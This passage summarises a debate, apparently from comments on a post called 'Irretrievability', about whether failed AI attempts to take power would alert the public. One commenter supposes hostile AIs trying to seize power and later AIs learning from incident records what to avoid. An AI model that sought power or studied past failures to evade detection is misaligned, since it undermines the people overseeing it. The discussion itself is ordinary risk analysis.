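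People may not treat an AI's clumsy attempt to take power as a warning. A commenter on *Irretrievability* worries that companies would hide the first failures, or describe them as ordinary security problems and fix only the security. After several such failures, the public might conclude that hostile AIs are not very dangerous, while later AIs learned from the records what to avoid. titotal thinks one feeble attempt at most would fool people, and that they would take the danger seriously if the attempts kept getting stronger.
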